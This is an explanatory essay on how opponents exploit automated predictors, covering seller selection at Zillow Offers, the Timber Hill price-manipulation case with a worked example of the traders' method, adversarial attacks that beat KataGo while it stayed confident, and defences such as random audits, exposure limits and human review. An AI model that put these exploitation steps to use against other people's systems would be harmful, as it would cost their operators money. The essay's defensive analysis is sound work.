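### Comparing random cases with chosen ones

Suppose the company checks the typical size of the model's errors (the root mean square). On a random sample of houses it is 5 per cent. On completed deals it is also 5 per cent, because the positive half of a symmetrical set of errors contains the same sizes as the whole set. Only the average with the sign kept is different: zero for the random houses and +4 per cent for the completed deals. The company should therefore measure

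gap = average signed error on cases the other party chose − average signed error on random cases

With 25 houses of each kind, the expected gap of 4 points is 3.4 times its standard error, so luck would be an unlikely explanation, though the gap wouldn't prove that anybody intended harm. A weaker effect takes much more data to detect. If only one seller in ten knew the true value and the others accepted or refused at random, the expected gap would be 0.4 points, and the company would need about 1,250 houses of each kind for it to reach two standard errors.

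The company has to draw the random sample before the other party makes any choice. Owners who ask for an offer may already have houses that the model overvalues, and a sample drawn from their requests would not show this. The company could pay independent valuers to inspect random houses across the whole area. The lender in the earlier examples has a harder task, because it would have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally reject, and bear the losses.

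When opponents change their inputs, the altered cases tend to collect near a decision boundary. If the published cut-off is 0.6 and applicants can raise their scores by up to 0.1, those with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 all raise them to 0.6. Staff who retested a random sample of all applicants would find an average inflation of only 0.005, compared with 0.05 if they sampled only applicants who had just passed.

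### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

The victim could instead investigate whenever the predictor's confidence is low, but the Go attacks show why it shouldn't rely on this. Wang and colleagues recorded KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning against the cyclic opponent, which captures large rings of stones. The estimates typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and then suddenly switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the opponent captured the ring. A low-confidence alarm would have gone off when the game was already lost.

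Other exploits will probably also rely on positions in which the victim is confidently wrong, because an opponent that searches for a way to win tends to find such positions. If KataGo had detected the danger earlier, it would have played to avoid it, and the attack would have failed.

The victim can still check its confidence against its results. If its forecasts of a 99 per cent chance of winning were accurate, it would lose two or more of ten such games only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so two losses are good grounds for an investigation. Wang and colleagues found that in games KataGo lost to the cyclic opponent, its forecasts were much less accurate than in games against itself, until about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This check reveals a problem only after some losses, so it suits a victim that can survive them and learns the results quickly.

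### How two traders moved Timber Hill's prices

Timber Hill, a specialist in automated trading, ran a program on the Oslo stock exchange that offered to buy and sell certain rarely traded shares throughout the day, earning the difference between its buying and selling prices. According to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program moved both prices after every trade, however few shares changed hands. In effect, it treated a tiny purchase as being as good a sign of demand as a large one.

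Two day traders discovered this independently and used it between November 2007 and March 2008. They had no special access to the program. Information Age reported that one of them told a newspaper the program's behaviour was fairly obvious after a few trades against it.

Suppose a program buys at 99 and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after any purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, which moves the prices to 100 and 102. Selling them back at 100 would lose 1,000. Instead, the trader buys ten shares each at 102, 103, 104 and 105, which raises the program's buying price to 104. If the program takes all 1,040 shares at that price, the trader makes 3,020. If the program had moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, the small purchases would have had almost no effect and the trader would have lost about 1,000.

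The real trades followed this pattern, or sometimes its reverse, with the sales first. The program lowered its price as the traders sold, so they got less for the last shares, and they occasionally lost money. Over 72 episodes, most of which took a few minutes, the traders made gross gains of 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, a combined average of about 5,500 kroner per episode.

The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms from December 2007. *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation on the case, lists the signs: large price swings within the day and the same three exchange members in every case, usually with 80 to 90 per cent of the volume. On 14 March 2008, the exchange halted trading in one of the shares. One of the dissenting Supreme Court judges thought a human trader would soon have realised that this way of trading kept losing money. With a program, it could go on for months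 because the people responsible for it didn't notice.

The Oslo District Court convicted both traders in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2012 by three to two. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor, points out in the presentation *Robotsaken* that all five judges thought the trades met the basic legal definition of market manipulation. The majority still decided, with some doubt, that punishment would be wrong, because the traders had acted openly, done little harm to the wider market and helped to remove an inefficiency. It also reasoned that a firm may sensibly accept a flaw in its program as a business cost if avoiding it would cost more. The dissenting judges replied that the traders had repeatedly created artificial prices purely for profit.

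Later cases might be decided differently, since the majority was narrow and the European rules have changed. But a firm shouldn't expect criminal law to protect a program whose flaw anyone can find by trading with it.

### Electricity, momentum ignition and spoofing

The table sets out Manheim's market examples from the first section: Enron's timing of maintenance, momentum ignition (luring other traders with real trades) and spoofing.

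| Case | What the victim assumed | What the opponent knew | Channel | Loss and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron in California | Maintenance schedules had nothing to do with prices | The criteria by which the market's program set prices | Timing the maintenance of plants or power lines | Prices moved in the owner's favour; Manheim calls this legal and gives no figure |
| Momentum ignition | Price movements reflected genuine demand | Other traders would follow the movement | Real trades | Victims buy or sell at bad prices; Manheim names no particular case |
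| Spoofing | Posted orders were genuine | Other traders react to posted orders | Orders soon cancelled | Also bad prices for victims; illegal, and by Manheim's account only alleged in high-frequency trading |

Manheim calls the Enron case legal, which may be right about the timing of maintenance but shouldn't be taken as a judgment on everything the company did in California. For spoofing, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, to impose a fine, quotes the current European rules. Their examples of manipulation include misleading or price-distorting orders, including algorithmic ones, that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

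Momentum ignition is harder to police because the trades are real. The Norwegian judges agreed that real trades can be manipulation but disagreed about whether to punish these. A firm whose program follows price movements should therefore test how far someone could move its prices with a small amount of money.

### Zillow Offers and the dispute over its losses

Zillow Offers, the house-buying business of the American property website Zillow, closely resembles the price model. It made homeowners cash offers based partly on an algorithm, then renovated and resold the houses it bought. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). That November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut its workforce by about a quarter. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to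 sell them for, and it expected another $240 million to $265 million in losses.

The argument that selection caused the losses comes mainly from Amit Seru, a Stanford finance professor whom Kiger (2021) interviewed for *Flip Flop*. Zillow's algorithm couldn't measure many things that matter to buyers, such as noise or how well the neighbours keep their lawns. The owner of an unusually good house would refuse an average price, while the owner of a flawed one would accept it. On this account, Zillow assumed that its errors would roughly cancel out, but sellers knew their own houses better and influenced which ones Zillow bought simply by accepting or refusing its offers.

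Seru had warned about this before the closure in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote and which found that companies like Zillow Offers can profit only from houses that are easy to value and sell. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a teaching case for business students, is more cautious and calls selection by sellers one possible reason for the failure. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reports that a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the company's listed houses found vast overpayment in some cities, which selection or another cause could explain.

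Zillow blamed its forecasts of future prices, which it said had been wrong "in both directions", according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Its result per house had swung by about 12 percentage points in two quarters, to an expected loss of 5 to 7 per cent. Selection pushes errors in only one direction. In the price model without any cut, the overpayment is 0.8 times the standard error, so selection alone could cause a 12-point swing only if the standard error rose by 15 points in half a year. On these figures, selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although Zillow had an interest in blaming an unpredictable market.

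A third explanation is that managers overrode the algorithm. Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) reprints court rulings in a lawsuit by investors, who allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7 per cent to catch up with competitors. Purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so contractors turned down work and left a backlog of unrenovated houses. Seru likewise thinks that Zillow bid above its own model for ordinary houses.

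These are allegations, and the rulings so far concern whether the investors may sue as a group. An appeals court ruled in September 2025 that they could. On 5 October 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to WLF's *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026), a notice from a legal group that had supported Zillow's request.

The price model suggests that a company could distinguish overpayment caused by selection from overpayment caused by managers' overrides if it recorded the model's estimate next to each final offer. If managers add 7 points to every offer, 92 per cent of sellers accept and the company overpays by 7.8 per cent. But the model's own estimates on those deals are only 0.8 per cent too high on average, because almost everyone accepts and there is little selection left. A company that records only the final offers may blame the model for overpayment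 its managers caused.

Selection probably caused some of Zillow's losses, but the public evidence doesn't show how much. Medicare's extra spending on private plans is a much larger current example, though it is also disputed.

### Settling for good enough

Some safety proposals limit how hard a system optimises. The system might take any option that is good enough, which is called satisficing, or choose at random among the better ones. Manheim accepts that such limits can prevent accidental over-optimisation, but says they aren't an effective defence against exploiters.

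The market with noisy scores from the first section shows why. A victim that took the highest-scoring good there bought one of the opponent's goods 86 per cent of the time. Suppose it instead picks at random among all goods that score at least 5, the true value of an honest good. About half of the honest goods and 27 per cent of the opponent's pass, so about 35 per cent of its purchases are bad. This is far fewer than before, but if the opponent responds by offering 40 goods instead of ten, the share rises to about 69 per cent. Against a fixed standard, the opponent can get more cases accepted by submitting more, up to the limit of its resources.

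### Limits, costs and delays

A limit on exposure works even if the victim knows nothing about its opponents. Before the first results arrive, the victim can expect to lose about

cases per day × days until the result is known × average loss per case

A company that buys ten houses a day, overpays by $12,000 on each and takes 120 days to resell them will have lost $14.4 million by the time the first results come in. Holding no more than 300 unsold houses at a time would limit that loss to $3.6 million, but the company would have to turn away good business once it reached the limit.

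A limit for each party is often too narrow, partly because an opponent may use several accounts. It would not have helped Zillow, because most people sell only one house at a time. Zillow needed a limit on its total inventory of unsold houses, which grew by more than 6,600 in one quarter. Timber Hill lost only about 5,500 kroner per episode, so a limit on each episode would probably not have been triggered. A running total of losses in each share, regardless of who was trading, would have been more useful.

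Making an input more expensive to change works well when the opponent changes inputs. In the trading example, suppose the program raises its prices only after somebody buys 1,000 shares, and lowers them only after somebody sells 1,000. To push the program's buying price up to 104, the opponent then has to buy 5,000 shares for 515,000, and gets only 510,000 for selling them back. But the program also reacts too slowly when small trades reflect real news, so a well-informed trader can keep buying from it at an old price. The measure doesn't help against selection either, since a house seller doesn't change any input.

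Delays help when an attack depends on speed. The Norwegian traders had to finish within a few minutes, before other people's trades disturbed the pattern, so a pause between price changes would have made their method riskier. But the delay has to come before the victim commits itself. If the house buyer keeps its offers open for a month while local prices move with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, sellers can wait to see which way prices go, and the average overpayment rises from 4.0 to 4.3 per cent. Delay also undermines a business like Zillow Offers, which offers customers a quick sale. And Manheim notes that slow systems are easier for faster ones to exploit, so delaying only the victim may make matters worse.

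### Second opinions and human review

A second estimate can work better than cutting every offer. Suppose the house buyer gets another estimate, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, and offers the average of the two. The standard error falls to 3.5 per cent and the overpayment to 2.8 per cent. Cutting every offer by 4 points would reduce the overpayment to the same level, but only 21 per cent of sellers would accept, compared with half when the buyer offers the average. The second estimate saves the buyer 1.2 per cent of the value of each house bought. Because half of the offers are rejected, the buyer pays for two extra estimates per purchase, so each must cost less than about 0.6 per cent of a house's value to be worthwhile.

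The benefit nearly disappears if both estimates tend to be wrong about the same houses. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the overpayment is still 3.8 per cent. A second Go program trained through self-play would therefore be a poor check on KataGo, because several such programs misjudge rings. The cyclic opponent's estimates of who would win were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly, so a network with different training might give an earlier warning. But the cyclic opponent's network had trained on games against KataGo, and a defender would need a similar opponent before using this check.

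Human reviewers may notice things a program can't represent. Expert witnesses in the Timber Hill case thought that a rational trader who saw the pattern repeat would understand what was happening, though the court added that this took a trained eye. But people are slow. The exchange's alarms began in December 2007, but it didn't assign an investigator until February or halt trading until mid-March. Manheim writes that human oversight is already infeasible in many systems and is unlikely to prevent exploitation better than people prevent it among themselves.

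Reviewers should see a random sample of cases as well as those with the most money at stake. If they see only the cases in which the predictor is unsure, they will miss attacks like the one on KataGo. Reviewers also need incentives that don't favour the opponent. If the investors' account of Zillow is right, managers who wanted more purchases made the overpayments worse, so a buyer might let reviewers lower offers but require separate approval to raise them. An opponent can also overload reviewers, as in the lender's manual check, so the victim has to decide in advance how to handle cases the reviewers can't reach. Leaving those cases undecided is safer than accepting them, but it delays some honest customers.

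### Withdrawing the predictor

When these measures fail, the victim can stop using the predictor. Manheim doubts that safer methods could stop such failures once exploitable systems are in use, unless those systems are recalled, and suggests adding failsafes so that systems fail gracefully. The victim should set the threshold for withdrawal before anyone is under pressure to keep a profitable system running.

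For the house buyer, the threshold could be an average overpayment three standard errors above the error on random houses. With a large random sample, an overpayment of 4 per cent would reach that level after about 14 resales. The best houses probably sell first, so early resales would understate the overpayment and detection would take somewhat longer. The buyer also has to adjust for changes in local prices between purchase and sale, or it may withdraw a good model whenever the market falls.

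Withdrawal doesn't end the losses immediately. Zillow Group expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had not finished buying when it announced the closure. A limit on exposure should therefore count signed contracts as well as houses owned.

The victim also needs a fallback if it withdraws the predictor, such as a simpler rule, manual decisions or a temporary stop to new business. Each costs money, which is wasted if the alarm is false. Some opponents may even want the predictor withdrawn. For example, a rival house buyer would gain if a few deliberately bad deals made the company stop buying. The threshold for withdrawal should therefore depend, where possible, on losses across many unrelated parties. If all the losses come from one party, the response should be smaller, such as refusing that party further business.
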